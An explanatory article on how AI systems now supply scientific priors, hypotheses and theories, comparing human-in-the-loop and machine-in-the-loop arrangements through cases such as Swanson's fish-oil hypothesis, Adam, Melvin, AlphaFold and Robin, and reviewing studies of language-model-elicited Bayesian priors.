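# Human-in-the-loop and machine-in-the-loop science: who governs research when AI supplies the priors, hypotheses and theories

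## How models came to supply ideas as well as calculations

In human-in-the-loop science, an automated process makes the decisions, and people correct, label or approve them. In machine-in-the-loop science, people make the decisions, using some material supplied by a machine. For most of the history of computing, scientists chose a question, wrote down a method and left the arithmetic to a computer. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also supply ideas, such as a guess about which drug to test before the calculation or an explanation of the result after it.

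### From a question to an accepted claim

In Raynaud's phenomenon, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) tested whether fish oil could help. There was reason to think it could, because the omega-3 fatty acids in fish oil make blood vessels respond better to a shortage of blood. That reason belongs to a theory, a connected set of claims that explains many observations and yields new hypotheses. A hypothesis is a narrower claim that someone puts forward for testing, in this case that patients who take fish oil will withstand cold for longer.

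The physicians randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long an attack took to begin. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, benefited, but those with the secondary form, which accompanies another illness, did not. Five of the eleven primary patients on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test at one of the later visits, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

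Whether a result like this becomes an accepted claim depends on whether other groups can repeat it and on how plausible the claim seemed before the new data came in. That earlier judgment of plausibility is called the prior. In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution; more loosely, it is a leaning towards some hypotheses over others. A prior in the loose sense shaped this research before the trial began, because somebody chose fish oil over many other foods as worth testing.

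Bayes' rule gives the exact way in which a prior and new data combine. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

In words, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data (the posterior) equals its probability before seeing the data (the prior), times the probability of seeing such data if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of seeing such data. When the unknown is a quantity, such as the number of minutes by which fish oil delays an attack, the same rule applies to every possible value, and the prior and posterior are both distributions over those values.

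The probability that a positive trial is right depends heavily on the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 dietary remedies are tested and 100 of them work. Trials come out positive for 80 per cent of the remedies that work and, by chance, for 5 per cent of those that don't. That makes 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so a remedy with a positive trial has a probability of 80/125, or 64 per cent, of working. If only 10 of the 1,000 work, that probability falls to about 14 per cent. A second, independent positive trial would raise the two figures to about 97 and 72 per cent. The prior therefore matters less as data accumulate, but a great deal of science relies on a single trial.

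### Language models and agents

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate, from a stretch of text, the probability of each word or piece of a word that might come next. In pretraining, an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in its training corpus, the body of text and data from which it learns. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by training it on examples of good answers and reinforcing answers that human raters or automated checks score highly. A model asked about the likely causes of a disease will offer some before others, even though developers never write down a list of hypotheses with probabilities. That ordering comes from its corpus and post-training, the wording of the question, and any documents a search has supplied.

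An agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out a task with many steps. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes a common design called ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a plan, calls a tool and uses the output to plan again, until it reaches the goal. The tool might be a chemical database, used to look up a boiling point. Larger systems divide the work among several agents, such as one for reading the literature and another for data analysis.

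### Before language models

Computers helped form scientific ideas decades before today's AI models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey, goes back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, and to BACON, which rediscovered known laws by searching for equations that fit tables of numbers. People posed the questions that both programs worked on.

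Don Swanson, who studied information at the University of Chicago, published the fish-oil hypothesis in 1986, three years before the trial described above. He had found it by accident while reading. One set of medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reported that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood, but no article had connected the two findings. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, count the hypothesis as a successful prediction. The trial supports that claim only for primary Raynaud's. The physicians also gave their own physiological reason for running the trial, so it is better evidence that Swanson was right than that his method prompted the research.

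In 1986 the machine was only a searchable database. Later came Arrowsmith, a program that lists topics that might bear on a problem the user picks, such as migraine. The user chooses one, and the program compares the titles of articles on both subjects, ignoring some 5,000 uninformative words, and displays the words the two sets share as possible links. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had presented seven cases. One consisted of eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen medical groups later reported supporting results. Swanson and Smalheiser don't say how many links led nowhere, so the method's hit rate can't be judged. Its makers wrote that the software served to "enhance and stimulate human ability to see connections". People still chose the question, decided which shared words meant anything and judged what deserved a trial.

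Adam, a robot that King and colleagues presented in 2009, took over more of the research cycle. Biologists knew of chemical reactions in yeast for which nobody had found the responsible gene. Adam's software proposed candidate genes, worked out which growth experiments would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis, so its priors and posteriors were explicit numbers. Of the 20 hypotheses Adam tested, 12 with no earlier evidence passed its statistical test, and the team confirmed three of the genes, all for one enzyme, by hand. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. He is judging his own invention, but the manual assays support the claim.

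People had decided much before Adam started. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam used as background knowledge, and they also designed the basic format of the experiments. For six of Adam's 20 hypotheses, the literature already contained strong evidence, and Adam had treated the genes as unknown only because its database was incomplete. This did no harm, and the team used the six to check the method. It is a small, early example of a machine's choice of hypotheses depending on what people had or had not loaded into it, and in Adam's case anyone with the database could find out why it had chosen the hypotheses it did.

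Mario Krenn's program Melvin had no background knowledge of that kind beyond the rules of quantum optics. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* tells how Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, had spent months at a blackboard with his colleagues in 2014, looking for an experiment that would produce a particular state of three photons:

|ψ⟩ = (|0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2⟩) / √3

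Each of the three photons can take three values, and all three always have the same value when measured. Krenn had not found an experimental design, so he wrote a program, ran it overnight and had one in the morning.

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how Melvin works. The physicists supply a toolbox of optical parts, a starting state and the criteria that a good result must meet. Melvin arranges parts at random, computes the resulting quantum state by symbolic algebra and compares it with the criteria. It discards failures, simplifies and reports successes, and can add the successes to the toolbox as building blocks for later searches. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, with some 10^15 possible arrangements, it found 51 experiments for different entangled states. Several of these experiments relied on techniques that the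 physicists had not known. Melvin could use only what was in the toolbox, however. The physicists had left out the filters that dim a beam, so it used beam splitters to discard half the light.

People have disagreed about what Melvin contributed. Krenn recalls that his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought the group had missed the design because they were "biased in some way". The state they wanted was symmetrical, but the apparatus that produces it is not. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the advance was more in speed than in insight, and that the group could have found the design themselves, though he conceded that they hadn't. Zeilinger's reading seems more useful here. The physicists had a prior in favour of symmetrical designs, which the random search lacked. A language model learns from what people have written, so by default it is not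 independent of their priors.

Physicists needed more than three more years to build the experiment. In *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) rank design programs by their results. Programs in the lowest class rediscover known solutions, while those in the highest produce designs that both work in the laboratory and lead to new scientific concepts. They place their own program, Melvin, in the highest class. But the concepts came from people who studied Melvin's output, which was possible because the solutions were short enough for a physicist to see why they worked.

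AlphaFold, a protein-structure system from the company DeepMind, looks at first like a return to calculation, because people had fixed the question, the data and the standard of success. Biologists had been trying for more than 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. They had determined around 100,000 structures by experiment, which a program could learn from, and they ran a regular blind test to score predictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

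In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with maps of the same proteins from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but the predictions' average correlation with the maps was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures that experimenters had worked out. In the parts that AlphaFold had marked as reliable, at least 7 per cent of the side chains were clearly incompatible with the data. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking by experiment any detail that matters. A program built for a fixed calculation had thus become a supplier of hypotheses, with more than 200 million in a public database, and its influence on what biologists study grew accordingly.

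Even then, few people would have said that AI supplied scientific ideas in general. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) distinguished three levels of AI in science: extracting information, making existing work more efficient, and discovering new laws. It put the first version of AlphaFold on the second level, treated the third as a goal, and said that generative AI had so far contributed little or nothing to fundamental science.

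### Hypotheses and whole studies from agents

Two years later, several groups had systems that started from just a question, including Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the researchers did and what the system did. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Its agents drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model then ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs, and the top one was to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris. Robin went through about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might have this effect, and ranked them the same way.

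Human researchers then tested the top five candidates, using fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had suggested because beads were what they had. One drug worked. Robin's analysis of the data led to a second round of ten candidates, including ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, which worked even better. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil produced a 7.5-fold increase over the control, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase.

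Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) call the work's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, on FutureHouse's website; *Nature* published the work in May 2026. The phrase goes somewhat too far, since people picked the disease, altered the test and told the analysis agent what kind of analysis to run. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the first successful drug to a single paper in Robin's search results. That paper had already reported the drug's effect on cells of this type, but nobody had proposed the drug for dry macular degeneration because of that effect. This follows Swanson's pattern, in which two findings are in print but nobody has linked them, except that here the program also picked the link.

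Robin is a later system than Adam but a less autonomous one. King grades systems from 0 to 5 by how little people need to intervene. By his definitions, Adam belongs on level 3 because it chose and ran its own experiments within a fixed question, whereas Robin belongs on level 2 because it needs people to select candidates and carry results back and forth. Robin has less control over its experiments than Adam had, but far more influence over what they investigate. Unlike Adam, it also keeps no record of its beliefs. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) makes this point about Google's system, which ranks hypotheses in a similar tournament and computes no explicit posterior. A high rank there means that a language model picked one text over another, so there is no probability to update with Bayes' rule.

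In 2026 teams of AI agents took on whole studies. Arai (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, reports on a laboratory in which agents proposed and rejected research questions about quantum spins in diamond. They derived the smallest number of calibration settings needed to predict how the spins respond to a family of microwave pulses, and designed experiments that could have refuted this result. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements then showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents marked the result inconclusive and changed the measurement protocol without relaxing the criteria for success, which the second experiment met. The result is narrow, but the agents supplied the question, theory and test, and people chose only the laboratory and field.

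*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial with more mixed results, in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents do research on a shared server for twelve weeks. People set the hardware, budgets and topics but were supposed to stay out of the code and the papers. The agents were good at finding errors, including their own, but produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their claims before publication. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so that anyone could check a result by running code. Automation seems to have gone furthest in this kind of research. Of the systems compared in *The more you automate, the less you see*, the ones that cover every stage from hypothesis to finished paper all work in computer science. In biomedicine, where tests are slow and expensive, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical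 Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

### What a model can now supply

A model can now supply all three things that the Raynaud's trial needed from people. The first is the prior. An analyst can ask a language model how likely it is that a food helps a circulatory disease and put the answer straight into Bayes' rule. In the invented example above, lowering the prior from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowered the resulting probability from 64 per cent to 14 per cent. A physician who chose either prior could defend it by citing earlier trials. A model can also produce a defence, but it may have little to do with the training corpus and post-training process that produced the figure, and for most commercial models only the developer can inspect those.

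There is a good argument that the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter. Swanson found the fish oil idea by accident, but that made no difference to whether fish oil delayed a patient's attack. The argument only covers hypotheses that are tested, however. Robin's tournaments had cut ten mechanisms to one, and the researchers then tested five of 30 drugs. Most of what the system considered was therefore never tested, and nobody can tell from the experimental data whether the ranking favoured drugs that people write about a lot. To find out, an outsider needs the rankings, the prompts and access to the model that did the judging. FutureHouse has published Robin's code and some example runs, so outsiders can inspect the workflow, but not the training of the language models inside it.

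A theory influences more of the later research than a single prior or hypothesis does, because it is used to generate the next hypotheses and set their priors. The derivation by the agents in Arai's laboratory was checked separately and then tested by experiment, which is about as much as a physicist could ask for with a result about calibration settings. In mathematics, where AI systems produced proofs of major conjectures in 2026, a computer can check every step. A broad theory in biology or economics cannot be fully checked in either way, so scientists would have to rely more on whether other people or agents find it convincing. If those agents learned from the same corpus as the one that proposed the theory, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a scientist who sees only the finished theory cannot tell how much weaker.

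## What "human-in-the-loop" and "machine-in-the-loop" mean

FutureHouse's researchers picked the disease and Robin ranked the drugs, so it isn't obvious who was running the project. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, sort such arrangements by who makes the decisions. Their example of a human-in-the-loop system is a program that recommends videos. People can flag a video as inappropriate, or feed the program bad advice on purpose, but the program still chooses what to show. Their example of AI-in-the-loop, another name for machine-in-the-loop, is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and gets a warning from a program that the patient has diabetes. She then decides whether to keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because the patient had never mentioned the diabetes.

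One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the work would continue without the machine. The physician would still treat the patient, though perhaps less well, but the video recommendations would stop.

Besides control, Natarajan and colleagues say the two kinds of system differ in where bias comes from and how they should be evaluated. A system that makes its own decisions picks up bias from historical data and from the people who teach it, so its designers have to judge how credible those people are. When a person decides, both the model's biases and the way the person reads its output matter. A physician who trusts the program only when it agrees with her will learn little from it. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of a system that decides alone, but the physician's program is worth having only if patients do better with it than without it. Similarly, a program that ranks hypotheses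 could rank drugs very accurately and still not help a laboratory that would have tested the same drugs anyway.

One arrangement can also contain the other. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined task, which a program can do while people correct it. The diagnosis and treatment around it are much less well defined, and Natarajan and colleagues want a person to make those decisions.

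### Other labels and looser uses

Other labels describe how closely people supervise an automated process. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls a human "in the loop" if the system takes no action without that person's approval. A human on the loop gets status updates and can guide the system while it acts independently. A human out of the loop gives at most some initial guidance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. None of these labels fits the physician, because she acts herself, with the machine commenting.

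Writers often use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely than this, or with the opposite meaning. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a computer runs a process and operators occasionally step in to reprogram it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes that origin, then applies the phrase both to people who mark emails as spam and to a crisis counsellor who works from messages that a program has classified. By the definition above, the counsellor's program is machine-in-the-loop. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), human-in-the-loop control means constant physical control, as when a person drives a car, which is nearly the reverse of the video example. *HLER* (2026) presents a "human-in-the-loop" system for economics in which researchers select the hypotheses and decide which manuscripts to take further. Readers therefore have to check who made which decisions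 in each paper that uses the label.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) prefer to drop the loop metaphor. In a real control loop, a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the same process. Most decision systems have no such return path, so putting the computer in the loop instead of the human is still misleading. By "humanwashing" they mean mentioning a human to make a system look safe without showing what difference the human makes. They are right that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" is not evidence of safety. But they also find Natarajan and colleagues' distinction useful, and it can be made without the word "loop".

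### What the labels leave out

A scientist can make the final decision even when an AI has already narrowed the options. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi separates execution-level tasks from agenda-setting ones. In an execution-level task, the machine pursues a goal that people have set, as AlphaFold did with protein structures. Agenda-setting means judging which questions, hypotheses or experiments are worth pursuing. Google's AI co-scientist does some of this when it proposes and ranks hypotheses. A biologist who uses either system makes the final decision, so both are machine-in-the-loop. But the co-scientist also affects what she works on, and such recommendations could steer a whole field if many scientists followed them.

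Khosrowi doubts that people could set the goals and values and leave the rest to the machine. Researchers often discover their goals along the way. In machine learning, for example, researchers noticed problems of bias and fairness as the work progressed, and these problems then changed its direction. A ranking of ideas may also contain values that the user can't see. A model trained to predict which ideas people will publish on will tend to favour well-funded topics. And scientists who need publications and grants have a reason to accept the machine's suggestion and start work on it. Khosrowi argues that these problems could occur but doesn't measure how often they do.

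A simple count shows how much a machine can settle while a person remains formally in charge. Suppose a model cuts 1,024 candidate hypotheses to 4, and a scientist picks 1 of the 4 to test. Getting from 1,024 to 1 takes ten successive halvings, since 2^10 = 1,024. They divide as follows:

model: log₂(1,024 / 4) = 8

scientist: log₂(4 / 1) = 2

Suppose a model cuts 1,024 candidates to a shortlist of four, and a scientist picks one. The scientist makes the final choice, so the arrangement counts as machine-in-the-loop, but the model did eight of the ten halvings needed to get from 1,024 candidates to one. With a shortlist of 32, the model and the scientist would have done five each.

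The count leaves out the scientist's choice of question, which adds another ten halvings to her share if she chose from about 1,000 that she could have worked on. It also treats all halvings as equal, though some matter more than others. If she would have dismissed all but 64 of the candidates at a glance, the model made only four of the six halvings that took any judgment, and the last choice between two good hypotheses may matter more than everything before it. If the model also wrote the list of 1,024, the count excludes any hypotheses the model failed to propose. The count also can't show whether the model changed the outcome, because a colleague might have come up with the same four hypotheses.

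Showing the scientist all 1,024 candidates would not help much, since few people would read them. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions far more easily than choose from a list of 2^20 options, about a million, although the two can amount to the same choice. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions about mechanism, cost or safety could likewise narrow the 1,024 candidates to one, though whoever wrote the questions would have some influence on the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this kind of back-and-forth "involved interaction". They call a single choice at the end "endpoint action", and the power only to accept or stop "trivial monitoring". They favour involved interaction for safety, but concede that it makes it harder to tell whose input caused a mistake.

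Short shortlists can help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a large study by Straitouri and colleagues in which an AI system narrowed people's options, and people using the system did better than either people or the AI alone. The designers had tuned how much choice to leave to people. Such tuning is harder with new hypotheses, because it can take years to learn which were right.

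### Three cases

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses four questions instead of a single label: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The table gives typical answers for a self-driving laboratory (an automated laboratory whose software uses each result to choose the next experiment), a scientist with a ranked list of hypotheses, and a reviewer who approves a finished paper by an AI system.

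| Arrangement | Objective | Next experiment | Execution | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving laboratory | People | Machine, within limits set by people | Machine | Machine, sometimes with human checks |
| Scientist with a ranked list | People | Machine ranks, scientist picks | Usually people | Usually people |
| Reviewer of a finished AI paper | People | Machine | Machine | Machine, then the reviewer |

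*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory that screened oxidants, chemicals that take electrons from others in a reaction. Researchers approved the experimental campaign and its limits. Within those limits, an agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted them, flagged samples that had failed to transfer, and identified the best oxidant and how much of it to use. A separate analysis of the signals gave the same ranking. The agent could not operate the instrument directly or change the limits. During the run, people were on the loop because the agent made the decisions without needing approval for each measurement. Over the whole project, the laboratory was machine-in-the-loop because the researchers decided what to study and what to do with the answer. The agent's task was execution-level under either description.

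Scales of autonomy disagree about such laboratories for a similar reason. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts the self-driving laboratory on level 5, full autonomy, and gives A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, as its example. A-Lab belongs on level 3 by King's definitions, because people fix the question and the range of possible experiments in advance. King's scale seems more informative here, because a laboratory can run for weeks without supervision and still have very little to choose from. Running unsupervised also doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A-Lab's makers reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, but Khosrowi notes that other researchers doubted it had discovered any new materials.

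The ranked list looks like a clear case of machine-in-the-loop. Natarajan and colleagues classify a physician who selects from AI-generated treatment plans this way. Robin shows how little selecting people can do in such a case. Its first round cut ten mechanisms to one and 30 drugs to five, which together equal about 5.9 halvings of the options. The experiment on those five drugs narrowed them to one, the remaining 2.3 halvings. After naming the disease, people had decided where to cut the list but had not chosen between the candidates on it.

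Human review can come even later. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, notes that with early systems that automate the whole research process, people only specify the question and evaluate the final output. This is human-in-the-loop because the system makes the research decisions and a person approves or corrects the result. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) gives the same grade, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", to Google's co-scientist and to The AI Scientist, a program that produces complete machine-learning papers. But a scientist who uses the co-scientist can drop a bad hypothesis before anyone spends money on it, while someone who reads a finished paper can reject it only after the experiments are over.

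If the reviewer can only accept or reject, this is trivial monitoring, and each verdict is worth one halving at most. When a reviewer accepts a share p of papers, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 if the reviewer accepts half the papers, about 0.29 if she accepts 95 per cent and 0 if she accepts them all. A low figure doesn't prove that she is careless, because the papers may be good. But *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) warns that autonomous systems can produce large volumes of research with methodological errors and unsupported claims, and that automated reviewers may repeat the errors.

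### Graded autonomy and empty approval

How much people should decide probably depends on the field. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues argue for "graded autonomy", in which machines act independently where data are plentiful and risks are low, and people keep more control elsewhere. They suggest near-total automation for fields with fast experimental feedback, such as materials science and molecular biology. Medicine and the social sciences, where results need more interpretation, would still rely on human judgment. People would act as a checkpoint in the loop and could add insights or ethical limits, and the division of labour would shift as the systems improved.

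Zenil and colleagues also try to say when people and machines should work together at all. They write the time that a joint research cycle takes as

T(H+M) = T(H) + T(M) + C

where T(H) is human time, T(M) is machine time and C is the cost of coordinating the two. Collaboration pays, they say, when the joint time is less than either the human or the machine would need alone. As written, this can never happen, because a sum of times can't be smaller than one of its parts. The idea works if the terms in the sum mean the time each spends on a share of the job. Suppose a person alone would need 100 hours and a machine alone 20. If the machine's share takes 8 hours and the person's takes 6, working together is faster only if coordination takes less than 6 hours.

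Speed is no use if the person makes the answer worse or doesn't improve it. Zenil and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Science involves both kinds of task, so it's hard to know how well these averages apply to it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a controlled study in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific output, and quality declined under full automation.

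The strength of graded autonomy therefore depends on what the human checkpoint does in practice. Formal approval can be meaningless when the person giving it has no time to check the decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping them when there are too many. Chiodo and colleagues give an extreme case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car's sensors detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the system didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before it. She had been looking down, and she was held liable rather than the company. Scientists rarely have to react in a fraction of a second, but a reviewer with too many AI papers to review is also short of time.

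Approval can mean just as little when the person has time but no alternatives to consider. A scientist who sees one proposed hypothesis, but not those the model discarded, can refuse it but has nothing to compare it with. Her approval may still make the result look better checked than it is, which is why *Autonomous Research Agents* warns against counting any human involvement as verification. The survey recommends testing human oversight as rigorously as any other check. A laboratory could do this by including papers with known errors among those a reviewer receives and counting how many she catches, and by having scientists choose their own candidates before they see the model's shortlist.

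## Statistical priors taken from AI models

When an AI model supplies a prior in the strict sense, as a probability distribution, anyone with the data can calculate how much it changed the result. Statisticians get such priors mainly by asking a language model for the distribution directly, or by having a model generate artificial data and using those data as the prior.

### Asking a language model for a distribution

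Statisticians call the first approach elicitation, and they practised it on human experts long before language models existed. Eliciting priors from people is slow, and the answers aren't always good. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review, notes that most people can't express what they know as probabilities, and that those who do when asked may not have thought about it very deeply. A language model is quicker and cheaper, so it would be useful even if its priors were only about as good as those from people.

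Most studies of the idea use a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several features. To predict heart disease from age, sex and blood pressure, for example, the equation multiplies each feature by a number, called its coefficient, and adds the results. The language model gives a best guess μ for each coefficient and a standard deviation τ for how far off the guess might be. The prior for each coefficient is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

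The simplest case has a single unknown number, such as the average number of minutes by which fish oil delays an attack of Raynaud's. If n patients have an average delay of x̄, and individual delays have a standard deviation of σ, Bayes' rule gives

posterior mean = (n × x̄ + k × μ) / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

The prior therefore counts for as much as k extra patients. Suppose delays have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and a model's guess is 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2. Then k = 400/4 = 100, and the guess would have about three times the weight of the data from 32 patients.

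A wrong guess can still help when data are scarce. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the condition. If δ is the distance between the guess and the truth, using the prior gives a smaller squared error on average than ignoring it when

n × (δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

If the true delay is 15 minutes, δ is 5 and the left side is 17n, so the prior helps in trials of up to 23 patients and hurts in larger ones. In very large trials the harm fades because the data outweigh the prior. The prior's standard deviation matters about as much as the guess, since the same guess with a standard deviation of 4 would have helped at any sample size.

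Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, had a language model rephrase the two parts of a task description ten times each, which made 100 prompts in all. Each prompt produced a normal distribution for every coefficient, and the prior was a mixture of all 100:

p(θ) = π₁ N(θ | μ₁, τ₁²) + … + π₁₀₀ N(θ | μ₁₀₀, τ₁₀₀²)

Here θ is the coefficient, N is a normal distribution and the π's are random weights that add up to 1. They tried this with three language models on one invented dataset and five medical ones. The most convincing test used a private dataset that the models could not have seen. It contained sensor readings from the homes of 78 people with dementia and 371 labelled days, on which clinicians had confirmed or ruled out a urinary tract infection. With the elicited priors, the equation reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled days. That was 220 days earlier in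 the study than with a standard prior, which gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Asking a model for its prior is not a reliable way to find out which prior it uses in other tasks. Capstick and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the features and asked it to predict the outcomes, then inferred coefficients from its predictions. These did not match the ones it had given as priors, and many were close to zero.

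Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model to propose priors for the risk factors for heart disease and for the ingredients that affect the strength of concrete. Each model had to give a more confident set and a more cautious one. The models got the directions of the effects right, predicting that men have a higher risk of heart disease than women and that adding water weakens concrete.

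The widths of the priors were much worse. For heart disease, all three models gave the higher confidence score to their more confident set, but Claude's and Gemini's confident priors agreed less well with the data than their cautious ones. ChatGPT's cautious priors were instead so wide that they carried almost no information. Riegler and colleagues measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prior matches what the data alone suggest and grows as the prior gives less probability to values that the data support. For the confident priors on concrete, the divergence averaged 1.09 for Gemini and 22.5 for ChatGPT. Some of the mismatch may come from the data, because 46 per cent of people in the heart dataset had the disease, far more than in the general population. A prior could therefore be right about the population and still disagree with the dataset. None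 of the priors improved predictions significantly, but both datasets were large enough to outweigh them.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence on 400 questions with known answers, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. They asked eleven models for ranges with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true answer. The ranges did so only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help. For questions from one American health survey, the models' typical estimate was 18 per cent, while the typical true figure was about 40 per cent.

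Such regular overconfidence is fairly easy to correct, provided there are similar questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30 per cent of the answers, expressed each error as a multiple of the width of the stated range, and found the multiple that would have covered 95 per cent of the errors. When they resized the remaining ranges by that multiple, the ranges contained close to 95 per cent of the true answers in most groups. This technique, called conformal prediction, assumes that the new questions are like the old ones, which is doubtful for a drug that nobody has tested.

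### Fewer patients in a trial?

A prior that could stand in for patients would be valuable in clinical trials, though regulators would want it justified. Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues, in *Had enough of experts?*, explored whether a language model could act as an interface to the scholarly literature and so help supply priors. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of those researchers, tried the idea on trial data in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, modelling side effects in 468 prostate-cancer patients at 125 sites. In their model, each site has its own average number of side effects per patient, and the prior affects how much those averages are expected to vary. They asked two language models for this prior, with and without details of the disease and at three levels of randomness. They compared the resulting predictions for unseen sites with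 those from an existing prior based on a meta-analysis.

In Arai and colleagues' results table, five of the twelve language-model priors beat the existing prior, one tied and six did worse, although they write that all of them beat it. A model trained specially on medical text did worse than the existing prior in five of its six settings.

Arai and colleagues' estimate that the language-model prior could reduce the number of patients needed by 66 is also weak. They based it on a score of −4.093 for that prior with 80 per cent of the training data, against −4.103 for the existing prior with all of it. The standard deviation between repeated runs was more than 0.1, which is more than ten times the difference between the scores. The language-model prior scored −4.094 with all of the data, so the last 66 patients made no visible difference. They may have made none with the existing prior either,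 but Arai and colleagues did not test that prior on less data.

### How often the elicited priors help

Zou and Liu's audit is a harder test than the earlier ones because they compared the language model's priors with the best of several standard priors centred on zero, including some whose width the data determine. They used a fixed rule to select 18 public prediction problems and gave each analysis 20 observations. The language model's prior reduced the prediction error on six problems, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent. It made little difference on eight and increased the error on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent. Two of those four used artificial data that did not match their descriptions, so the model had little chance of supplying a useful prior. A small, cheap Google model supplied the priors for all 18 problems, and a stronger one might do better.

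Much of the error seems to arise because the models tend to report the effect of a feature on its own, while a regression coefficient should give its effect with the other features held fixed. Houses with more bathrooms, for instance, sell for more partly because they are bigger. A model that reports the whole price difference will overstate the value of an extra bathroom in a house of a given size.

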